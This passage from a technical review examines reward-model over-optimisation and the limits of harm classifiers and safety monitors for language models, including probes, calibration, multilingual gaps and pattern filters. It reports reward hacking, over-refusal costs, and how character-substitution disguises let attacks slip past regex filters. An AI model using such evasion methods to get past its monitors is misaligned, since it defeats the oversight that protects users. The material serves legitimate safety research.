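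*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, which applies the worst-case rule to language models trained with a variant of DPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts, trains a model on each, and weights every answer by the lowest probability any of the models gives it, apart from a correction for each prompt. If three models give an answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01, its weight is 0.01. Training on separate data should make shared errors less likely, although the models still start from the same network and learn from the same kind of data.

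PEPO generates an answer by drawing one from a single model and accepting it with a probability equal to the answer's weight divided by the probability that model assigns to it. If the weights of all possible answers add up to 0.25, this takes four attempts on average. With long answers, the models may overlap so little that PEPO needs far more attempts, so Barla and colleagues also offer an approximation that works token by token. They prove that the method needs data covering only a good policy, not every policy that training might reach, but the proof is for finite lists of prompts and answers. In their tests, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also did well with 34 billion.

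### The caution penalty

Yu and colleagues subtract a novelty score, the feature-prediction error described earlier, from the reward model's score. Training the extra network requires only sample answers from the language model, not new preference labels. They trained it only on answers to school maths problems (GSM8K), then tested the method on GSM8K, harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), using best-of-N sampling from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best N, then at N = 512.

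| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K and a smaller part of it on the other two. On both harder tests, the method in the last row, which ignores the reward model and chooses the most familiar-looking answer, worked best. On GSM8K, the best mix in a separate comparison gave the penalty 80% of the weight. The reward model in these tests was therefore not much use at large N, and part of the penalty's benefit comes from giving the reward model less weight.

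The penalty for unfamiliar answers may also have acted partly as a format check. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, even though it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. This penalty is useful where good answers have a standard form, but it would also lower the scores of correct solutions that are unusual.

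The experiments also confirm that the extra network works worse if it learns too well. Larger versions predicted the reward model's features with about half the error of the small ones, but their final accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones.

Best-of-N sampling is a fairly mild test of the penalised score, because every candidate comes from the original language model. At N = 512, the KL divergence from that model is at most about 5.2. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further and could find answers with both a wrongly high reward and a low penalty. Yu and colleagues didn't train a language model against the penalised score, so their results don't show how well it would work in that setting.

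### Conservative training before optimisation

Some methods apply pessimism to the language model's earlier training instead of to the score. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can make later over-optimisation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage as the total amount by which reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded accuracy, relative to its starting value.

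| β | Damage | Average disagreement of the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage increases with β, but this is weak evidence. Three unrelated results would come out in increasing order one time in six, and the paper gives no error ranges. The second-stage penalty also gets stronger as β rises, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of conservative early training.

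The damage measure is fragile too. Dividing by a starting value near zero produces very large numbers, and for the lowest β the gap between relative reward and relative accuracy swung to about minus three million. The measure counts only positive gaps, so it leaves out these swings. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means relative reward was below relative accuracy, the opposite of over-optimisation.

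The proposed explanation fits the data poorly. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's answers less varied, which pushes them outside the reward models' training data. But the three models had almost the same entropy, which measures this variety (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative model's answers were the closest to the reward models' training data. In the appendix, Sahoo and colleagues even derive that entropy can't fall as β rises, which contradicts the proposition they set out to prove.

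The study also doesn't test pessimistic scores, because its second stage maximised the average of the reward models and didn't penalise their disagreement. It is still plausible that a conservative starting model doesn't protect against over-optimisation in later training.

A stronger objection to pessimism is that it rules out good options along with bad ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the learner always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out 90% of the time. A learner without the penalty can try the second machine and keep whichever is better. Over 100 plays, it would lose about 5 wins by trying the second machine ten times if that machine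 never pays out, and gain 40 by playing only the second machine if it pays out 90% of the time.

Ni and colleagues' method has no such penalty and performed about as well as leading conservative methods across 33 datasets, mostly of simulated robots. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. However, their learner receives the real outcome of each trial during use. A language model trained against a fixed reward model receives only that model's score, so it can't learn that an unfamiliar answer was bad. The objection matters more where people or a reliable test can check new answers.

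### Rules in place of a learned score

For some tasks, designers can replace the reward model with a rule. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run submitted code on test cases. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible, because they resist manipulation, and a learned reward model for other tasks, including creative writing.

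In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further and used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks. They had observed that in large-scale training, the model being trained exploits a neural reward model, and retraining the reward model would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. Their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

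When the reward comes from a reliable rule, the model can also move far from its reference. Guo and colleagues set the KL coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. This would be a poor safeguard with a learned reward, because any behavior the model had already learned that exploits the reward's faults would become part of the new reference.

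In the last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, rules scored answers to maths, code and logic tasks, while reward models scored answers to general requests for helpfulness or safety. Another rule rewarded reasoning in the right language, which slightly reduced performance. The learned rewards were used only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where answers score highly without being good. The type of task determines whether rules or a reward model score an answer, regardless of how unfamiliar the answer is. For general requests, the reward model's only fallbacks are the KL penalty and the 400-step limit.

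A rule can check something exactly and still miss what the designer wants. A program that stores the expected outputs passes its test cases, and a wrong argument can end in the right number. Better results after training also don't prove that the rule caused the improvement. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. Designers should therefore compare the rule with random rewards before crediting it for the improvement.

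### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Another fallback is a second model that is slower but more accurate. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 6,800 human comparisons to predict which of two answers is better. It returns an uncertainty score that grows as a pair's features move away from the training data. When this score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons about it and chooses the better answer or declares a tie.

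Reinforcement learning needs only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The language model writes four answers, and each one's training signal is its average advantage over the other three. The system can therefore use the small model for some pairs and the judge for others.

Xu and colleagues used RM-Bench, a test in which style often conflicts with correctness, to compare sending the judge the most uncertain pairs with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

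| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain | Time, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

Sending 44% of the pairs to the judge gives about 69% of the possible gain. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so selecting them has a smaller advantage over random selection when both get the same amount of judging time. Interpolation between the rows suggests that random selection would reach about 75% accuracy in 2,200 seconds, which reduces the advantage at that point from 3.1 percentage points to about 2.

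The benefit depends on the judge being better than the small model. In maths, sending 44% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5%, and the judge alone scored 95.7%. On safety questions, there was little to gain because the small model already scored 91.2% and the judge scored 92.0%. A judge that is much better than the small model at maths may therefore be only slightly better at judging harm.

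The effect on trained language models was small. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests scored by another language model, the win rate was 28.1% with no judge and 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs. It was 28.5% when the judge decided a similar number of random pairs, and 26.5% when it decided a random 6%, which is worse than with no judge. Better labels shouldn't do that much harm, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

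During training, if the small model is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, the gate never sends pairs with such answers to the judge, and the language model will learn to produce them. Tests on fixed benchmarks can't reveal this, and the training run, one pass through about 20,000 prompts, may have been too short to show it.

### Tasks without a rule

No program can check whether an essay is good, advice is wise or an answer is harmful. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, they used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate, and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. They trained the reward models for this part on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared for helpfulness, and on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

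The last stage raised DeepSeek-R1's Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. It is hard to know how well this worked, because the helpfulness comparisons used the Arena-Hard prompt format, so the reward and the test may share biases. Some of the Arena-Hard gain could be over-optimisation that the test can't detect.

Fresh human labels are the most direct remedy, because they turn unfamiliar answers into familiar ones. Xu and colleagues suggest having people label the most uncertain pairs and adding those labels to the training data. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model at each of k equal stages. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, b·d·ln k, which would move the peak k times as far from the starting model. They expect this to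 fail beyond some number of stages. New labels also don't correct the human raters' own mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only looks correct.

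## Harm classifiers on unfamiliar text

A harm classifier may judge a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation. Engineers have three common ways to build one. They can fine-tune a small language model, such as BERT, so that its last layer outputs a probability of harm. They can give a general language model a written policy and ask whether the text breaks it. Or they can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes another language model's internal activations as input.

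Some classifiers fall between these forms. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe". A one-word answer leaves no threshold to adjust, but designers can convert the model's internal scores for the two words into a probability. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues did this with a small version of Llama Guard in *Trust The Typical* (2026), and its AUROC for telling offensive posts from harmless prompts rose from 0.60 to 0.82.

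A prompted model needs no training examples, but its results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to find malicious instructions hidden in documents, using four versions of the prompt. The most cautious version caught 93% of them and wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, while the least cautious caught 11% and wrongly flagged 1.4%.

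### Tests that hold out a whole dataset

Most tests of harm classifiers use examples from the same datasets as the training data. To measure how much this inflates a probe's score, Fomin collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. The prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training) and instructions hidden in emails or other documents. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time for testing and trained on the rest. For three other language models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

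Part of this drop could be an artefact, because the second figure pools scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. Measuring accuracy on one dataset at a time avoids this problem.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset seen in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
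| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron dataset consists of ordinary work emails. A probe trained on similar emails flagged under 1% of them, while a probe trained without such emails flagged 17%.

One likely cause of the gap is that many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. This is easy to do, since a separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But it can't be the only cause, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Removing the directions in activation space that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on one held-out dataset, but lowered it by 34 on another and by 1.75 overall. Fomin tried six other remedies, and none came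 close to closing the gap.

The failures are also hard to predict. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B and one on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B both had an AUROC above 0.99 in the standard test. On one held-out dataset of hidden instructions, the Llama probe caught 98.9%, while the Qwen probe caught none.

Fomin also compared the probe, at a threshold of 0.9, with other classifiers. One of these was Prompt Guard 2, a small fine-tuned model from Meta.

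| Text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | Probe, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Hidden instructions caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Harmless text flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

No form of classifier is best on every task. Llama Guard does very well on plain harmful requests, the task Meta built it for, and poorly on the others. The comparison is probably a little unfair to the probe, because the other models may have seen some of these datasets in training.

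### Calibration and new topics

When a well-calibrated classifier gives texts an 80% probability of harm, about 80% of them are harmful. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports errors of 0.125 to 0.198 for four general language models acting as moderators. Dividing each model's scores by a fitted constant, the temperature, cut these errors to between 0.035 and 0.051. The best temperatures were between about 6 and 8, so the models had been far too confident. A temperature of 6 lowers a confidence of 99.995% to 84%.

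However, the temperature was fitted on one random half of the data and tested on the other, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar text. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used 13 datasets held out of training to test models that estimate whether a harm classifier's verdict is right. These models did better than assuming the classifier was always right, but the best still had a calibration error of 0.206. With estimates off by about 20 points on average, a designer couldn't reliably pick out the verdicts with at least a 10% chance of error to send to a fallback.

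A classifier can miss almost all harmful prompts on a new topic if they involve a kind of harm it never learned. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 3% to 6% of prompts asking for misinformation, depending on the language. Google trained ShieldGemma on other harms, such as harassment and hate speech, so the low rate reflects a gap in the model's policy as much as classification error.

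Familiar words in a new context can be less of a problem. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tests a classifier on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Although the classifier was trained on a different dataset, it wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts.

### Changes of language

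Translation changes a text's language while keeping its topic. The PolyGuard benchmark has about 29,000 answers in 17 languages, many translated from the English data used for the WildGuard classifier. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores on this benchmark. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Classifier | English | French | Korean | Arabic |
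|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5 | 71.8 | 65.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 55.4 | 51.9 | 46.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 77.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 79.3 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

WildGuard loses 30 points in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard, which was trained on many languages, loses less than one. But multilingual training doesn't always prevent large drops. The multilingual classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) stays within 4.4 points of its English score in Arabic and in the European and East Asian languages, but falls to 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi.

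A classifier can also do well in languages that were missing from its safety training. *CREST* (2025) reports that its larger classifier beat all the others in the comparison in French, Italian and Portuguese, although its safety training included none of these languages. Its results in untrained low-resource languages (those with little text online) were close to its results in trained ones. The underlying language model's earlier training presumably included these languages, so they weren't completely unfamiliar.

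Larger models seem to handle unfamiliar text better. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tests classifiers on 100 simple harmful prompts. If its scores are F1, as the values suggest, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 98 of the prompts in English and 61 in Bengali, while the 8-billion-parameter version caught 98 in English and 91 in Bengali.

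Small differences in tables of classifier scores mean little. *HaloGuard 2.0* compares two sets of published results for five classifiers on the same labels. For four of them, the scores differ by under two points between the two sets, but ShieldGemma 9B scores 31.8 in one and 46.8 in the other.

### Recognising harm without acting on it

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests that a classifier can fail in a new language even though it understands the text, because training never tested its decision boundary there. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, make a similar argument about language models that refuse harmful requests. They tested three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource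 ones, such as Swahili and Khmer.

To test whether the models still detected the harm, Aziz and colleagues averaged each model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, using ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's position along it is its harm score. Removing this direction cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in one model and to below 15% in the others, so the direction does affect refusal. In most languages, the score also separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages tended to score lower than those in high-resource ones.

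A classifier can separate harmful text from harmless text and still miss half of the harmful text. Suppose, for example, that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | 0 | −1 |
| Average harmful score | 4 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Harm caught with a threshold of 2 | 98% | 50% |
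| Harm caught with a threshold of 0.5 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The lower threshold would flag 31% of harmless prompts in English but only 7% in the other language, so each language again needs its own threshold. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved the results.

The title of their paper overstates the evidence. They built a classifier from the harm directions, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, and strengthened the harm direction whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. The models then refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones. If the models' only problem had been failing to act on a clear harm signal, the classifier should rarely have missed the harmful requests they still answered. It had labelled 94% of these as harmless in Gemma, 50% in Llama and 32% in Qwen. Without examples from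 the target language, the method made Llama less selective than it was with no intervention.

The harm score may also measure something besides harm. Harmful and harmless prompts in such tests often come from different collections, and if they do here, part of the separation could reflect their source, as in Fomin's datasets. This is less likely for Gemma, whose classifiers also did well on two other safety benchmarks, with a balanced accuracy of up to 93%. Llama's classifiers did much worse, at 56% and 65% before calibration with an example from the new data.

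Models do not always fail more often in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, and 22 configurations failed most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok rarely seemed to misunderstand the prompts. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in another language, although a few translation mistakes mattered, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car".

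These models often retain useful information about harm in unfamiliar languages, but not always enough. A designer can check this with a small labelled sample in the target language. If the AUROC is high but the classifier misses a lot of harm, a new threshold may be enough. If the AUROC is low, no threshold will help, and the system needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the same classifier.

### Certificates in activation space

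A labelled sample can't show how a classifier will treat texts outside it. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove how a classifier behaves across a whole region of possible inputs. Text has no useful measure of distance, so they define the region by the classifier's activations. They run known harmful texts through the classifier, record the activations just before its last layer, and draw a box around them.

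The last layer computes z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b from the activations x and converts z into a probability with the sigmoid function. The probability rises with z, so the lowest probability in the box is at the corner where z is lowest. If each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, this corner gives

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the probability at z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, the box contains a gap.

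Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 1, and two harmful texts have activations (0, 1) and (3, 2). Their z values are 0 and 5, so their probabilities of harm are 50% and 99%. In the smallest box containing both points, the corner with the lowest probability is (0, 2), where z is −1 and the probability is 27%. With a threshold of 40%, the classifier catches both texts but would miss harmful texts with activations near that corner, though there may be no such texts.

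Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and drew boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. They found gaps in all three classifiers, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones. Some of the toxic texts themselves scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, so the gaps aren't purely artefacts of the boxes. But this also makes the proof less informative, because the single box contains every text used to draw it. One missed text therefore guarantees a gap, and running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have found that text.

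They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful activations and calculated how much of the probability lay above each of two thresholds. The first threshold gives the best balance between catches and false alarms on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts, and the second is low enough to catch all 100 harmful ones. The false alarm rates below follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Classifier | Coverage, best threshold | False alarms | Coverage, low threshold | False alarms |
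|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |

At the low threshold, BERT flagged every harmful text but also most of the harmless ones. Its 55% at the best threshold, 0.48, implies that the average harmful text scored close to 0.5. All three classifiers had been trained on a different dataset, so this could be an example of scores drifting towards the middle of the range.

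Coverage also differs from the share of real texts caught. At its best threshold, BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test texts, and Llama caught all 100. Coverage depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the activations, and for Llama the researchers had to use a simplified distribution that ignores correlations between activations.

Even a box without gaps would guarantee little about unfamiliar text. The guarantee would apply only to texts whose activations land inside the box, and the proof doesn't cover where the earlier layers put a new text. In one test, Llama's single box contained only 23 of 100 new harmful texts of the same kind. Harms missing from the original texts, such as privacy violations, have no region. No one can convert a gap back into a prompt either, so engineers can't read the failure or add it to the training data.

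### Flagging whatever is unusual

Ganguly and colleagues' method, T3, instead learns what ordinary safe prompts look like and flags anything that differs, so it needs no harmful examples. They used about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions. Three embedding models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and T3 measures where the prompt lies relative to its neighbours. One measurement is whether the prompt is as close to some safe prompt as that safe prompt's own nearest neighbours are. A simple model fitted to the safe prompts' measurements then gives each new prompt a novelty score.

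The table shows results for one version of T3. The last column is the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

| Source of harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench (blunt harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
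| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The best results are hard to interpret because the safe prompts always came from T3's own collections. A detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions would score very well on OffensEval. A fairer test would include harmless tweets among the safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues took both safe and unsafe examples from one source, a set of paired answers in which people had preferred one to the other, no method did significantly better than chance. This test was unusually hard because the two answers were often nearly identical and some of the "safe" ones contained profanity.

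The results across languages have the same weakness, since they don't show that T3 would let harmless messages in other languages pass. T3 was trained on English, and its AUROC for toxic prompts was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages. But if all the safe prompts were in English, a detector that flagged every Hindi message would also score well on toxic Hindi.

Harmful text isn't necessarily unusual. Ganguly and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.25 on BeaverTails. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the harmful prompts usually looked more typical than the safe ones. This makes sense, because a short, grammatical request for something dangerous resembles one for a recipe. T3's better results on AdvBench show that the choice of measurement matters, but neither method did well on BeaverTails. People who try to get past a monitor also choose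 inputs that look familiar.

Unusual text isn't necessarily harmful. The Enron emails were unfamiliar to Fomin's probe but harmless, and most people who write in Khmer aren't asking for anything dangerous. Blocking unusual text would mostly penalize users whose language, job or writing style was missing from the collection of safe prompts.

Typicality is therefore more useful as a novelty score than as a measure of harm. Ganguly and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which T3 screens for outliers and a reasoning model judges borderline cases. T3 is fast enough for this. Checking every 20 tokens added about 6% to the time a small language model took to answer 5,000 prompts. But such a screen would send a plainly worded harmful request to the ordinary classifier, which still has to be good at recognising harm in familiar language.

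## What a language-model monitor can fall back to

When a robot's collision model is unreliable, the robot can often brake, but a language-model monitor has no single equivalent. Designers mostly choose among six fallbacks, which differ in the resources they need and the errors they tend to produce.

| Fallback | Usual trigger | What it does | Typical error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | A match with a list or pattern | Allows or blocks an action | Misjudges cases its author didn't foresee | Writing and updating the rules |
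| Refusal | A high harm score | Replaces the answer | Turns away harmless requests | Lost help |
| Warning | Suspicious text | Adds a note to the model's input | Lets harm through if the model ignores it | A short delay |
| Stronger classifier | An uncertain score | Judges the case again | Repeats the weaker classifier's mistakes | Computing power and delay |
| Restricted mode | Doubt about the user | Removes some content or functions | Restricts people who don't need it | Lost functions, identity checks |
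| Person | Repeated blocks or high stakes | Approves or rejects | Approves out of habit | Wages and waiting |

### Exact rules for actions

An exact rule has no training data, so it doesn't become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. For an agent (a language model that uses tools such as a command line), the rule can be an allowlist of actions that need no further check, or a permission that limits the agent to certain files or services.

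*Parallax* (2026) compares rules with a learned classifier on 50 legitimate actions, such as reading files and building software. The exact rules and simple heuristics blocked none of them. A classifier trained to spot malicious instructions in text blocked 14, each with a confidence of 1.00, and a second evaluator that considers context blocked 4 more. In the default configuration, the types of action that the classifier tends to misjudge go straight to the second evaluator, and the system blocked none of the 50. With so few actions tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The classifier's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong, so the type of action was a better trigger for the fallback.

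A person or a learned model still has to choose the permissions. If a learned model does, it still makes errors on unfamiliar tasks, even though the system enforces its choices exactly. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a small fine-tuned classifier removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and a prompted Claude Haiku did so in 11%.

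Permissions can also be too broad. *Ajar* (2026) tests whether defences allow calls that a task doesn't need, such as reading the wrong file during a banking task. Across five defences, it found that designers can't tell how much unnecessary access a defence allows from its success on ordinary tasks or its resistance to attacks, so they have to measure it separately.

### Policies that a guard can enforce exactly

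Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out which policies a guard can enforce without error. A guard is a program that reads an output and blocks or passes it. They assume the language model could produce any finite text. A guard can then block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether it breaks the policy.

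If an algorithm can classify any text, the guard can run it, which proves one direction. For the other direction, a perfect guard gives us such an algorithm. We search for a prompt that makes the model produce the text, then give both the prompt and the text to the guard. The search always succeeds because the model can produce any text.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts, because a guard with finitely many errors could be made perfect by adding a list of exceptions. For the same reason, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

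The rule "no writes outside this folder" can be decidable or undecidable, depending on whether the system checks a program's code or its actions. A program might perform a long calculation and write outside the folder only if the calculation ends. To judge every such program correctly from its code, a guard would have to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A monitor that watches the program run only has to check the destination of each write and stop the forbidden ones. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if the designers have specified the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it.

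The policy "no harmful advice" is different because nobody has specified exactly which texts it forbids. Amer and colleagues study a precise substitute, in which an imaginary reader carries out any instructions perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. Whether a message would lead this reader to a harmful act is undecidable. Real people aren't such readers, and Amer and colleagues note that the result isn't a theorem about persuasion. For real advice, the more immediate problem is that people disagree about what is harmful.

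The theorem is only a weak argument against harm classifiers. Real systems limit answer length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and a perfect guard exists in principle even if nobody can build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, because the infinitely many misjudged texts could all be texts nobody ever writes. The theorem is a stronger argument for controlling actions when they happen instead of predicting them from text.

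### Pattern filters

A pattern filter applies an exact rule to text, but the patterns are only a stand-in for harm. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that searches prompts with regular expressions, which are formulas for matching strings of characters. The patterns cover jailbreak phrasing, injected instructions and ten categories of harm. When a pattern matches, the harness adds relevant safety guidance to the model's instructions, and if the risk score is high enough, it replaces a step-by-step answer with a refusal. It also marks outside documents as untrusted data, a technique called spotlighting.

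The patterns flagged 38.7% of attacks and 5.3% of harmless prompts. Simple disguises, such as replacing letters with digits or look-alike characters, cut the share of attacks flagged to 0.4%. Converting these characters back before searching for the patterns raised that share to 45.8% without adding false alarms, but an attacker can look for a disguise that the conversion doesn't cover.

Khan and colleagues ran the harness with six language models. It significantly reduced the rate of unsafe answers in the two models that started with the highest rates, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%. These were two significant results among 18 tests, and chance alone would produce about one. The patterns probably weren't responsible for the improvement, because the models handled flagged attacks no more safely than unflagged ones. The general safety instructions and spotlighting are more likely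 causes.

The harness also had a serious design fault. When no pattern matched, it told the model that it had detected no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. With disguised attacks, this made two models more dangerous than they were without the harness, raising the share of harmful tool tasks they completed from 0% to 16% in Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 12% to 28% in MAI Code 1.1 Flash. Each increase is only four tasks out of 25, but the mechanism is plausible, since an attack that gets past the filter also triggers the instruction to complete the task.

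Rewording the message cut the two rates to 0% and 8%, but also made models refuse more harmless tool tasks. When a monitor finds nothing in an unfamiliar text, that is little evidence that the text is safe, so no other protection should be relaxed because of it.

### Refusals

A refusal is quick, takes little compute, and reliably keeps a harmful answer from the user, but it is easy to overuse. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, point out that a monitor that judges only the request will block many requests that the model would have handled safely, perhaps by declining on its own or answering with a suitable caution.

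Li and Zhan's alternative, OutGuard, uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be harmful. Its training labels depend on the answer, so a dangerous request that the model refuses counts as safe. In models that accept both images and text, they report far fewer unnecessary refusals at a similar level of safety. OutGuard is still a learned classifier and can fail on unfamiliar activations.

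Refusing can also be the more harmful choice. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may be about to mix them. Amer and colleagues observe more generally that withholding permitted information can keep people from recognising a danger or finding a remedy. For a question about an overdose, a needless refusal may do almost as much harm as a miss, and the earlier rule then sets the threshold near 50% instead of 1%. A single refusal threshold for all topics therefore makes little sense.

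### Warnings passed to the model

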